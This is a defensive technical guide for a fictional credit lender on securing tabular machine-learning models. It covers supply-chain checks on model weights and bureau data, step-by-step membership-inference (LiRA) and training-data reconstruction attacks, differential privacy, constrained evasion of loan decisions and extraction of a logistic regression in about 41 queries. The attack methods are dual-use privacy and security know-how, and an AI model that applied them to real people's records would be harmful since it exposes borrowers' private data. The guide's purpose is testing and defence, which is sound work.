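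The lender should check which Hugging Face account the weights come from, because another account has a copy of the TabPFN-3 model card, Prior Labs' *Model Overview*, that still names Prior Labs as the developer. The lender should also record the exact file and revision. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* added two files to the official repository that had the same weights as the originals but prepared the input data differently. An inventory entry of "TabPFN-3" would not show which file the lender had tested.

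The current version, TabPFN-3.5, comes as a safetensors file. Older versions came as .ckpt files, which the software loaded with a pickle-based function, according to ryannichols827's proposed code change, *Add SafeTensors checkpoint loading support*. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, which provides that function, has by default refused to call functions outside a short approved list when loading a file. Kellas and colleagues found that this restriction blocked at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories they examined. Users of a blocked model may be tempted to turn the restriction off, and some libraries, including Flair, turn it off automatically.

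To load the model in isolation, the lender downloads the weights on a connected machine and copies them to an offline one. Prior Labs' *how to access gated models* warns that the software still tries to download missing weights when pointed to a local folder, so the lender also has to block network access. The lender should keep the original file name because the software uses it to identify the model's version, and treats a file with no version in its name as TabPFN-2.

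The lender can sometimes rule a model out from its card, before any testing. For TabPFN-2.6, Prior Labs' *Model Overview* warns that performance can degrade above 50,000 rows, and the lender has 200,000. TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows, but its weights have a non-commercial licence, so the lender would need a commercial one to score real applicants. The 2.6 card also describes the training data as purely synthetic. If so, the weights contain no real borrowers' records, but the lender's only evidence for this is the maker's statement.

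Finally, the lender compares the model with its own boosted trees on recent loans with final labels, using its protected reference set and calculating results for each group of borrowers. This would reveal poor accuracy but would probably miss a backdoor in the weights, because nobody at the lender knows which trigger to try.

### A bought credit-bureau dataset

The same checks work for data, with some changes. In this invented example, a bureau sends the lender a monthly file on its borrowers' debts elsewhere.

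The lender records the supplier, the delivery date and the date to which each value refers. It asks the bureau to sign the file digitally, and gets the key for checking signatures when the contract is agreed, separately from the data. It accepts plain formats such as CSV and refuses pickle files, which data scientists also use to save tables. A malware scan won't find much in a CSV file, so the lender also compares the columns, ranges and number of rows with last month's. The file stays in a separate database that the training job cannot access until someone approves the file. The bureau's description of each column takes the place of the model card.

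A lender that reports its loans to a credit bureau can test the bureau's data by picking 500 of those loans and comparing the bureau's version with its own records. Ten scattered mismatches are probably ordinary errors, but ten that all involve one broker's customers need investigating.

The lender should also check that the file shows what the bureau knew when each loan was made. For a loan made in March 2025, it needs the bureau's values from March 2025. Today's values already reflect any default since then, which is what the model is supposed to predict, so a model trained on them would do very well in tests and badly on new applicants. Checking the signature would not reveal this problem, because the signature would be valid for any file the bureau meant to send.

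### Supplier review and contracts

HITRUST requires hash or signature checks on downloaded models, software packages and datasets, and a review of the model card before an outside model goes live. The organisation must also evaluate the security of its commercial suppliers when it takes them on and routinely afterwards, and put its AI security requirements in their contracts. The supplier requirements don't cover volunteers who maintain free libraries, so the lender depends on its own checks for those libraries. The lender can inherit a supplier's results for the hash checks but must review its suppliers itself.

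NIST lists two relevant controls among the candidates for its overlay. SR-4, on provenance, covers recording where components and data came from, and SR-11, on component authenticity, covers keeping counterfeit components out. NIST's outline does not yet explain how to apply either control to a model file.

The lender can borrow contract terms from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for American healthcare organisations. Its sample terms cover data ownership, the supplier's use of the data to train its own models, update management, performance standards and liability. The guide also recommends advance notice of changes and new validation after each update. Advance notice is probably the most valuable of these to the lender. If the bureau starts calculating a debt figure differently, the column keeps its name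 and the training job runs normally, but the model's scores change.

A small lender may not get such terms from a large bureau, and the guide criticizes one-sided contracts. Without them, comparing each month's file with the previous one is the lender's best chance of noticing the change before the model trains on it.

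## Measuring and limiting what the model reveals about people in its training data

The checks so far stop harmful material from entering the lender's model, but the model can also reveal information. The person in the lender's register who wants to know whether a neighbour borrowed needs only a broker who will submit the neighbour's details as if for a new application and tell him the score.

### Why training rows get different scores

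Training pulls the model's predictions towards the labels of the training rows. Its predictions therefore tend to be more accurate for those rows than for similar people outside the table. The size of the difference depends on how many similar rows there are.

Suppose a leaf of a decision tree contains 20 past loans, three of which defaulted, including Anna's. The tree therefore predicts a 15% risk of default. Without her loan, the leaf would contain two defaults in 19 loans, and the tree would predict 10.5%. In a leaf with 300 defaults in 2,000 loans, removing hers would change the prediction from 15% to 14.96%, which is too little to notice. If hers were the only loan in the leaf, the tree would predict a 100% risk for anyone assigned to that leaf.

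Borrowers with unusual combinations of features are more exposed than those who resemble thousands of others. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) found that XGBoost models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy were generally easier to attack. But a small gap does not show that every borrower is protected, because a few exposed borrowers hardly affect an average over 200,000 loans.

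### From one threshold to a test for each person

The simplest attack applies one threshold to everybody. The attacker sends in a person's 40 values, notes the probability the model gives to the outcome he knows is true, and guesses that the person was in the training data if that probability is above, say, 90%. Early attacks worked this way, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024).

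The attack mostly measures how easy a person is to predict. The model gives a civil servant with no debts a 99% chance of repaying whether or not her loan is in the training table, so the attack wrongly flags her when it isn't. Anna's profile looked fairly safe, so the model gives her only a 33% chance of default even though it was trained on her default, and the attack misses her.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, works out what score each particular person would get in either case. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, treat it as a choice between two worlds, one in which the training data included the person and one in which it didn't:

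1. The attacker collects records similar to the lender's and trains many models of his own, called shadow models. Half of them learn from Anna's row and half don't.
2. He asks each shadow model for the probability p of Anna's true outcome and converts it to s = ln(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. He fits one bell curve to the "in" values and another to the "out" values. Each needs only a mean and a variance.
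4. He queries the lender's model once, converts the answer in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve: Λ = f_in(s) / f_out(s).
5. He guesses "member" if Λ is above a threshold.

Suppose the "in" values for Anna average −0.6, which is a 35% chance of default, and the "out" values average −1.5, or 18%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.3. The lender's model gives Anna a 33% chance of default, which converts to −0.7. That is a third of a standard deviation from the "in" average and 2.7 standard deviations from the "out" average, so Λ is about 33. Anna's score is therefore about 33 times as likely if her loan was in the table than if it wasn't, even though the threshold attack did not flag it.

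According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test finds more members at the same rate of false alarms, provided the two curves are right, but in practice they are estimates. The attacker also has to know Anna's features and outcome, or guess them well.

Training a hundred shadow models takes some computing time, but other versions of the attack take less. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "offline" form that needs only the "out" curve, so the attacker can train the models before knowing whom to look up. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer variant that needs only one or two comparison models. It also points out that the attacker has to query the target model only once per record. A limit on queries therefore does little against this attack, though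 it helps against copying the model.

### Why testers fix the false-positive rate

Researchers usually report the share of people in the training data that an attack correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags only 1% or 0.1% of people outside the data (the false-positive rate). Average accuracy is a poor measure of harm because an attack that is right about 55% of people is useless for learning about a particular person. An attack that flags very few people but is nearly always right about them can do real harm, though its average accuracy may be lower.

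Even a low false-positive rate has to be read together with the share of candidates who really are members. Take an attack that finds 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and apply it to 100,000 people:

| | Half of them are members | One in a hundred is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (2%) | 1,000 of 50,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Non-members flagged (0.1%) | 50 of 50,000 | 99 of 99,000 |
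| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 17% |

Laboratory tests nearly always use the first column. The second column applies to someone who runs a purchased mailing list through the lender's model, and five out of six of his flags are wrong. For someone who checks one neighbour, the relevant share is how likely he already thought it was that the neighbour had borrowed. If he had good reason to suspect it, a flag comes close to confirming it.

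### What the attacks achieve on tables

The clearest recent measurements are of tabular foundation models, which read the customers' labelled rows each time they make a prediction. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN on five small public tables. AUC measures how well the attack ranks members above non-members, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| What the attacker sees | Can he add rows to the table? | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
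|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label only | No | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Probability (LiRA) | No | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Predicted label only | Yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| Probability (LiRA) | Yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The second row is closest to a broker's position. A per-dataset table in the same paper averages 17.3% for what appears to be the same attack, mostly because the attack found 64% on one dataset. The best single-threshold attack had an AUC of only 0.55, so a tester who tries nothing else will underestimate the leak.

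In the last two rows, the attacker plants copies of the person's record with the wrong label, much as Alparslan did to flip predictions. If the genuine record is already in the training table, the attacker needs more copies to change the model's prediction. On a table of 1,000 German loans, LiRA found 4.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate without planted copies, and 99.8% with 20 copies. Few outsiders could plant rows with chosen labels in the lender's table, and an employee who can do so can probably read the table anyway.

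Larger tables leaked less in some cases. At a 1% false positive rate, LiRA identified 3.8% of members in a census dataset with 48,842 rows and 10.4% in an electricity dataset with 38,474 rows.

An attack's average success rate can understate the risk to the most exposed people. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, tested each of 1,014 maternal-health records separately by giving the models 4,000 different random halves of the table. The attack's average AUC per record was 0.69 for TabPFN and 0.71 for TabICL. For the most exposed 5% of records, the AUC was at least 0.86 for TabPFN and 0.98 for TabICL, and for the few most exposed records the attack was almost always right.

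Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained on seven medical datasets, with measures against overfitting. Across all patients, the attacks did little better than guessing, but on every dataset they succeeded almost perfectly against a small group. One dataset held records of 201,213 emergency department patients with 64 clinical features, which a neural network used to predict who would be admitted. Patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among its most exposed 1% of records as in the whole table. An attacker who knew only age, sex, main complaint and vital signs still did well against some patients.

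The evidence on tree ensembles is harder to interpret. Preen and Smith ran LiRA on decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, with about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. They checked two low false-positive rates, and the attack found significantly more members than guessing would in only 451 combinations at one rate and 97 at the other. But four of the six datasets had 5,000 rows or fewer, and success at such low rates is hard to detect with so few records. With 500 non-members, for example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% doesn't allow even one false alarm. When Preen and Smith instead compared the records that the attack ranked highest with those it ranked lowest, the difference was almost always significant. These results show that tree ensembles leak, but the lender can't use them to estimate how much its own model leaks.

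A foundation model that has been fine-tuned (trained further) on real tables may also carry data from them in its parameters. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) fine-tuned a model on ten tasks, repeating the same rows for up to 500 passes to encourage memorisation. They found a detectable signal of memorisation in eight tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67. When they trained on several tasks together and drew the rows at random, the signal remained in only one task and appeared only after ten passes, more than developers normally use. A lender using such a model should worry first about the loan records it supplies with each prediction.

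### Recovering values and whole rows

Membership is one bit of information. Three other attacks try to recover more.

In *attribute inference*, the attacker has most of a person's record and wants the rest. Suppose he knows everything about Anna's loan except her income, and knows that she defaulted. He submits the record with each plausible income in turn and picks the one for which the model gives the highest probability of default. This may work, but often because the model has learned how income relates to default in general, which allows similar guesses about people who never borrowed. Only the attacker's extra success on people in the training data is a leak from that data. Removing Anna's loan from the training data would prevent that extra success, but the attacker could still make guesses based on the general pattern for as long as the lender used the model.

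*Model inversion* starts from an output and searches for inputs that produce it. An attacker could search the lender's model for the combination of features with the highest predicted risk and obtain a sketch of a typical defaulter. The sketch usually describes no real person, but it would embarrass the lender if it showed that the model relies heavily on something like postcode. Inversion is a bigger threat where each output corresponds to one person, as in face recognition. Preen and Smith recount that research on attacks of this general kind grew quickly after Fredrikson and colleagues showed that models can reveal aspects of their training data.

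*Reconstruction* recovers actual rows of the training data. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, using only the information that libraries such as scikit-learn store in a random forest. A example with three borrowers and two trees shows the principle. The first tree's leaves contain one self-employed borrower, who defaulted, and two employees, who repaid. The second tree's leaves contain one borrower over 60, who defaulted, and two younger ones, who repaid. Only one borrower defaulted, so that person must be both self-employed and over 60, and the other two must be younger employees, which completes the table.

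For real random forests, Ferry and colleagues used a solver to search for the table that best fits all the trees at once. When every tree was trained on all the rows, the solver could recover the whole table, even from a few trees. When each tree was trained on a random sample of rows drawn with replacement, scikit-learn's default, the solver still recovered most of the data.

This attack needs the model file, so a broker can't carry it out through the API, but a departing data scientist could. Ferry and colleagues did not try it on boosted trees like the lender's, which store adjustments to a score instead of counts of defaults. But XGBoost files record a weighted count of the training rows that reached each branch, so the lender shouldn't assume that boosting protects against the attack. It should restrict access to a model file at least as tightly as access to the loan table, and be cautious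 about sending one to a consultant who isn't allowed to see the loans.

### Does membership matter?

For many company tables, it hardly matters if an attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the training data. The data used to predict pump failures may contain no people. If a supermarket trains a model on all its loyalty-card holders, membership reveals only that somebody shops there. The attacker also needs most of a person's record to test for membership, and anyone who has that probably already knows more sensitive things about the person. Knolle and colleagues partly agree, writing that membership may be benign where a model's training data came from a general population.

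If everyone in a table has something in common, an attack that shows a person is in the training data also reveals that shared trait. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so a successful attack reveals a person's diagnosis to someone who had only their blood results.

Similarly, membership in a mainstream mortgage lender's table reveals little, but membership in a payday lender's table suggests money trouble, which could interest an employer or an ex-husband in a custody dispute. One lender can have both kinds of model. Its credit model covers all its borrowers, but if it also trains a model on defaulted loans alone to predict how much it will recover, everybody in that table has defaulted. The lender should protect the recovery model more strictly, even if fewer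 people use it.

Testing for membership is also useful where membership itself is harmless. Membership is the most general kind of leak, as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* explains, and attacks that recover values or rows are stronger. If a good attack can't tell whether Anna's exact record was in the table, an attacker probably can't rebuild that record from the model's answers. A successful membership attack is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that rows can be rebuilt.

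The register's "low" rating for this attack still seems fair for the fictional lender, but the lender shouldn't set its protection budget based on its own losses alone.

### Removing data and simplifying the model

The easiest protection is to leave data out, since no attack on the model can recover a column that the model never used. For HITRUST's review of training data, the lender can retrain without each column in turn and drop those whose absence makes no measurable difference to accuracy. Wahdany and colleagues found a moderate tendency for tables with more columns to leak more, so dropping columns may also make membership harder to infer. However, an attacker who once had to know 40 values about Anna may now need only 25.

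Removing old rows from the table protects people only in models trained afterward. If the lender deletes Anna's loan in June, the model it trained in May still reflects that loan, and so does every older version on a backup disk. A deletion policy for the table must therefore also set a date for deleting old model files.

Removing only the most exposed rows works less well than expected. Capano and Böhler warn of a "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the outermost layer of unusual rows leaves others exposed in their place. Correct treatment of similar applicants may also depend on keeping those unusual rows in the training data.

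Regularisation, meaning any setting that stops a model from fitting its training rows too closely, often reduces the model's performance very little. Preen and Smith found much the same risky settings across datasets: deep trees, many trees and small leaves. Simple rules they derived from one hospital dataset identified the riskiest fifth of XGBoost settings on five others with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 80% for calling every setting safe. In one case, avoiding the risky settings for a random forest lowered the best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. A larger minimum leaf size also gives some protection from poisoning.

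### Differential privacy and what its guarantee is worth

All these measures lower the risk by an amount that somebody has to measure. Differential privacy gives a guarantee in advance. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two tables D and D′ that differ in one person's row, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differentially private training limits how much any single row can influence the result, then adds random noise. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. δ is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail, and sensible values are well below one divided by the number of rows.

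The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D contain Anna's row and D′ not, and let S be all the results that would make the attacker say "member". The probability on the left is then his true-positive rate and the probability on the right is his false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet, and however much the attacker knows about the other borrowers. With δ at one in a million, the limits are:

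| False-positive rate | Most members an attack can find at ε = 1 | At ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | No limit (298%) |
| 1% | 2.7% | No limit (2,981%) |

At ε = 1 the guarantee is strong. If half the candidates are members, at most 73% of the attacker's flags at a 0.1% false-positive rate are correct, and if one in a hundred is a member, at most 2.7% are. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula puts no limit on the share of members an attacker can identify once the attacker accepts more than about one false alarm per 3,000 non-members. Applying the definition the other way round lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful. A buyer therefore can't rely on a supplier's claim of "differential privacy" unless the supplier also gives ε.

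A model can be well protected even when its formal guarantee is weak. Wahdany and colleagues built a private version of TabPFN that divides the customers' rows among many copies of the model, has the copies vote on labels for made-up rows, and adds noise to the votes. Only the labelled made-up rows go into the final model. At ε = 10, where the formula gives no useful guarantee, LiRA did barely better than guessing on the German loans. This result covers only one attack on one table, and the lender would be relying on a test result, just as it would with regularisation.

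#### What it costs in accuracy

Privacy protection greatly reduces accuracy on small tables. Wahdany and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, where 50% is guessing. Over five tables with 748 to 5,404 rows, TabPFN averaged 76.7% without protection. They report 71.2% for their private version at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1, but their results for individual tables average closer to 64% at ε = 10, so these figures are rough. A neural network with conventional private training scored about 52% at both values of ε.

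On larger tables, the cost can almost disappear. Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared private methods on 33 tables, including three about credit. They state privacy as μ instead of ε: telling two neighbouring tables apart is no easier than telling a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on μ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this limits an attack to 0.12% of members for μ = 0.05, 0.36% for μ = 0.4 and 6.8% for μ = 1.6. PrivTab, their own foundation model, turns the customers' rows into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that. The table shows how well the models ranked borrowers by AUC:

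| Table | Rows | PrivTab: μ = 0.05 / 0.4 / 1.6 | Private logistic regression: μ = 0.05 / 0.4 / 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 1,000 | 0.584 / 0.707 / 0.733 | 0.589 / 0.688 / 0.710 |
| Home-equity credit lines | 10,459 | 0.765 / 0.785 / 0.786 | 0.753 / 0.777 / 0.779 |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.743 / 0.750 / 0.751 | 0.709 / 0.716 / 0.716 |

Moving from the weakest to the strongest privacy reduced PrivTab's performance by 0.149 on the smallest table and by 0.008 on the largest. The loss is smaller on the larger table because the noise has to hide the effect of any one row, which matters less among 30,000 rows than among 1,000. With 200,000 loans, the noise itself might reduce the performance of the lender's model very little.

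The lender would lose more predictive performance by changing its model. It uses boosted trees, and neither study tested a private version of those. Averaged over all 33 tables, PrivTab at μ = 0.4 scored 0.026 below ordinary logistic regression, which is itself often weaker than boosted trees. Alrawajfeh and colleagues also left column scaling out of the privacy accounting in this comparison. A lender would have to include it, which adds noise.

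#### Three ways to lose the guarantee

Retraining weakens the privacy guarantee. If each of twelve monthly models has μ = 0.4 and an attacker keeps the predictions from all of them, the combined value is 0.4 × √12, or about 1.4. The largest share of training records the attacker can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate then rises from 0.36% to 4.4%. After five years of monthly models that include the same loan, it is about 50%. A lender that wants a lasting guarantee must retrain less often or add more noise each time.

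Differential privacy is defined for a single row, so a borrower with several loans gets weaker protection. Preen and Smith note that ε is multiplied by the number of rows in a group, so three loans at ε = 1 give their borrower a guarantee of ε = 3. Knolle and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, some patients with several records were easier to identify than the guarantee for a single record allows. They recommend calculating the guarantee per patient.

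The third is a mistake in the software. Alrawajfeh and colleagues list errors in the accounting, the amount of noise and the code, and note that choosing a model's settings by looking at private data also reduces privacy. They used a proof checker to verify the central steps of their mathematics, then attacked the running program, because a proof about a formula doesn't show that the code follows it.

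The lender can reasonably start by giving the credit model fewer columns and larger leaves, then measure the result. Differential privacy makes more sense for the recovery model, a clinic's model, or any model the company plans to give to outsiders, because the company cannot patch a copy it has already handed over.

### What a tester should run and report

Some checks take little enough computation to repeat with every monthly model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss (its average error) on test data to its loss on training data. The lender already calculates both losses, so it can track this ratio with almost no extra work. If the ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.6 after someone changes the tree depth, that is a reason to run the full attack.

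Preen and Smith add checks that statistics offices have long applied to published tables. The tester looks for loans that share their score, to two or three decimals, with fewer than ten other training loans. The tester also looks for scores of almost exactly 0% or 100%, and compares the number of values stored in the trees with the number of loans. Models that failed these checks were nearly always vulnerable to LiRA, but many that passed were too, so the checks can be used to reject a model early but not to approve one.

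The full attack is worth running before the first release, whenever the settings or columns change substantially, and perhaps once a year. For the lender it would go like this:

1. Remove exact duplicates and keep all of a borrower's loans together.
2. Train 200 models with the live settings, each on a random half of the borrowers. Every borrower is then in about 100 models and out of the other 100. Boosted trees train quickly, so this should take hours and not weeks.
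3. Record each model's score for every loan, in the form that brokers receive it, including any rounding.
4. Treat each of ten models in turn as the target and run LiRA with the other 199.
5. Calculate an AUC for every borrower, using the highest value among that person's loans, and see which groups appear too often among the most exposed 1%.
6. Hide the income column and compare how often the model gives it away for members and for non-members.

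Step 2 avoids using the lender's newer loans, which are kept out of training, as the non-members. Interest rates and loan sizes have changed, so the attack could succeed by recognising when a loan was made. Capano and Böhler guard against this kind of false result by ensuring that members and non-members come from closely matching distributions.

Random halves also provide enough non-members for a stable estimate, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% among 100,000 non-members means 100 false alarms. Results for single borrowers are noisier. With 200 models, chance alone will push the AUC of several unexposed borrowers above 0.65. Alrawajfeh and colleagues used 4,000 draws and reported the lower end of each record's margin of error. The lender could rerun the attack with more models for the few hundred borrowers who appear most exposed.

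A report on the fictional credit model might contain these results:

| Measure | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Members found at 0.1% false positives | 0.24% | Guessing would find 0.1% |
| Correct flags if one candidate in a hundred borrowed | 2.4% | A mailing-list search would be useless |
| Borrowers with an AUC above 0.9 | 35 | The attack nearly always works on these people |
| Income guessed correctly | 31% of members, 30% of others | Almost all of this is ordinary prediction |
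| People who can copy the model file | 14, of whom 5 may not see the loan table | Withdraw access from the five |

The report should also state what the attacker knew and which scores they saw, how many models the tester trained, and which version of the live model the settings came from. If the lender claims differential privacy, the report should give ε and δ, and state whether the guarantee protects a loan or a borrower and how many monthly models it covers.

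The lender has to choose its own pass mark before it sees the results. It might allow the attack to identify up to 0.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, and allow no borrower to have a confirmed AUC above 0.9. The model in the table would then meet the first limit but fail the second because of 35 people. The data scientists would double the minimum leaf size, check the effect on accuracy, and run the attack again on every borrower, since the second run may expose some who looked safe in the first.

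## Protecting the prediction service from evasion and model copying

A broker with access to the lender's prediction service can try different versions of an application until the model approves one, which is evasion, or collect enough scores to build a copy of the model, which is extraction. Attackers often combine the two, because they can test applications on a private copy without the lender noticing.

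### How a loan application differs from a photograph

Much of the research on evasion concerns images. An attacker can alter every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone noticing, as long as the total change is small, so tests on images limit the distance between the original and altered pictures. For a loan application, distance is a poor measure of what an attacker can do.

Some columns are out of his reach. An applicant chooses the amount and the term, but the credit bureau records the missed payments. Other columns depend on each other. For a loan of A dollars over t months at a monthly interest rate r,

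instalment = A · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

At 1% monthly interest, a $10,000 loan costs $332 a month over 36 months and $263 a month over 48. If an attack program lowers the instalment to $263 but leaves the term at 36 months, the application's figures are inconsistent. Many models also store a category, such as employment status, as a row of zeros with a single one. An attack program designed for images may replace these values with fractions, producing an invalid record such as 0.6 employed and 0.4 self-employed.

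Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that many published tests count such records as successful attacks. Their free testing tool, AURORA, can repair altered records before scoring them, and it gives implausible ones less weight. However, AURORA measures plausibility by a distance calculated partly from column medians, not by the money or effort the applicant would need to make the change.

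### Finding the cheapest change

*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes attacks on tables as a trade-off between the attacker's costs and gains, within limits such as columns that he can't change. For the lender, this becomes:

minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < t and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here x is the true application, x′ is the altered one, and c is the cost of the change. f is the predicted risk of default, t is the lender's limit, and A(x) contains every application the applicant could submit.

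In this invented example, the lender uses logistic regression and approves applicants who score below 8%. An applicant for $10,000 over 36 months scores 12%. The model produces each score by converting a sum into a probability. A sum of −1.99 gives 12% and a sum of −2.44 gives 8%, so the applicant needs to lower the sum by 0.45.

| Change | Effect on the sum | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
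| State the purpose as "car repair" instead of "paying off debts" | −0.20 | Nothing, if nobody checks |
| Borrow $8,000 instead of $10,000 | −0.30 | $250 to raise the rest elsewhere |
| Repay over 48 months instead of 36 | −0.35 | $683 in extra interest |
| Remove a recent missed payment | −0.70 | Impossible: the bureau supplies this value |

No single change the applicant can make is enough. The cheapest combination is to state a false purpose and take the smaller loan, which costs $250 and lowers the predicted risk to 7.6%. If the lender starts paying the garage directly, a false purpose no longer works, and the applicant has to take the smaller loan and the longer term, which together cost about $800.

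Some of these changes harm the lender more than others. A smaller loan is easier to repay, so an applicant who asks for less may deserve the lower score. A false purpose lowers the score without lowering the risk. The lender should worry most about columns that people can change without changing the risk. The applicant's costs also do little to deter a broker, who earns his $400 commission while the applicant pays the interest.

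A boosted-tree model's score changes in jumps. Borrowing $10 less may change nothing, while borrowing $100 less may take the applicant below a threshold that many of the trees share. An attacker who doesn't know the thresholds has to find them by trying different values.

### What attacks achieve in tests

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on nine models, using public data on loans, web addresses and intensive-care patients. The attacker knew everything about the model and could move each record by a distance of up to 0.5. The altered records had to satisfy the rules of their dataset, and the loan data had nine such rules. The attack, called CAA, takes ten steps in the direction that changes the prediction fastest, then runs 100 rounds of a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising records.

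The table shows each model's recall before and after the attack. Recall is the share of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that a model detects. STG and TabNet are neural networks for tabular data.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
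| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

STG was the most robust model on all three datasets, but two neural networks can differ more from each other than either does from XGBoost, so whether a model is neural or tree-based is not a useful guide to its robustness. The two foundation models are older versions than the ones Alparslan poisoned, and newer versions may behave differently.

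Full knowledge of the model matters less for attacking trees than this setting suggests. The first part of CAA doesn't work on trees, so all the successful attacks came from the genetic search, which needs only the model's probabilities. A broker could run the same kind of search through the API if the lender allowed enough queries.

An attacker might not need many queries, because he can prepare altered records on a different model. Djilani and colleagues built altered loan records on one model and tested them on another. Records designed to fool VIME, a neural network, reduced XGBoost's recall to 10.2%, as low as attacking XGBoost directly. The attack's success also depended on the attacker's data. When he used his own TabPFNv2 to attack another TabPFNv2, recall fell to 9.2% if he had the same labelled rows as the target, to 32.6% if he had other rows from the same source, and to 46.0%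 if he had only a tenth of the target's rows.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the rules of the test. The study used Lending Club loans and measured PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks the rare positive cases above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.20 because 20% of the loans defaulted. A neural network scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 after it, so the attack roughly reversed the ranking.

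Nearly all of those altered loans were invalid. When Zeng and colleagues discarded the ones that broke a rule, such as the instalment formula, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained out of about 26,800 test loans. They then gave the attack program the rules from the start and let it change only what a borrower controls, such as income, purpose, amount and term, and it produced 2,832 valid applications that changed the model's decision. A lender that tests its model with an ordinary attack tool and filters the results afterwards could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

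On a set of online payments, restricting the attack to columns a fraudster controls had the opposite effect. Valid successes fell from about 94 to about four, because most of the useful information was in columns the fraudster couldn't change.

For XGBoost, Zeng and colleagues ran only attacks that ignored the rules. On the loans, they list about 290 changed decisions, compared with about 2,800 for the neural network. That is a much better result for trees than Djilani and colleagues found, but the attacks and measures differ. Zeng and colleagues also say their attack budget is a distance in standardised units and doesn't represent money. The lender can't take a figure for its own model from either study, so it will have to run the attack on that model.

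### Copying a logistic regression with 41 queries

Suppose a logistic regression with 40 features returns exact probabilities. The attacker reverses the last step of the calculation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₀x₄₀

The attacker knows p because the service returned it, and he knows every x because he submitted it. That leaves 41 unknowns, the constant and the 40 weights, and each query gives him one linear equation. Forty-one queries are enough to solve for them if no equation follows from the others.

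The easiest first query is an application in which every value is zero. If the service returns 5.00%, the intercept is b₀ = ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94. Next, the attacker changes only the column for a recent missed payment from 0 to 1. The service returns 9.59%, which is −2.24 in log-odds, so the weight of a missed payment is 0.70. The attacker can find the other 39 weights with 39 more queries.

An attacker can copy the model by submitting the details of 41 real applicants. If the applicants differ enough from one another, their details give him 41 equations that a laptop can solve at once. The simplest check would reject an application full of zeros, but it would not catch these applications because their details are true.

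In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test. At Google's prices at the time, copying a model cost less than ten cents. Copying took more queries when the service first sorted each value into ranges, as Amazon's did by default, because they had to locate the edges of the ranges. A model trained on census data then took 1,485 queries.

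### Why trees need more queries

An attacker can't copy a decision tree by solving equations, because the score is the same throughout each leaf. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the score to identify the leaf. They varied one value of an input at a time until the score changed, which meant that the input had moved to another leaf. They then kept halving the interval to locate the threshold. If debt ranges from 0% to 100% of income, it takes ten queries to locate one threshold to within 0.1 percentage points.

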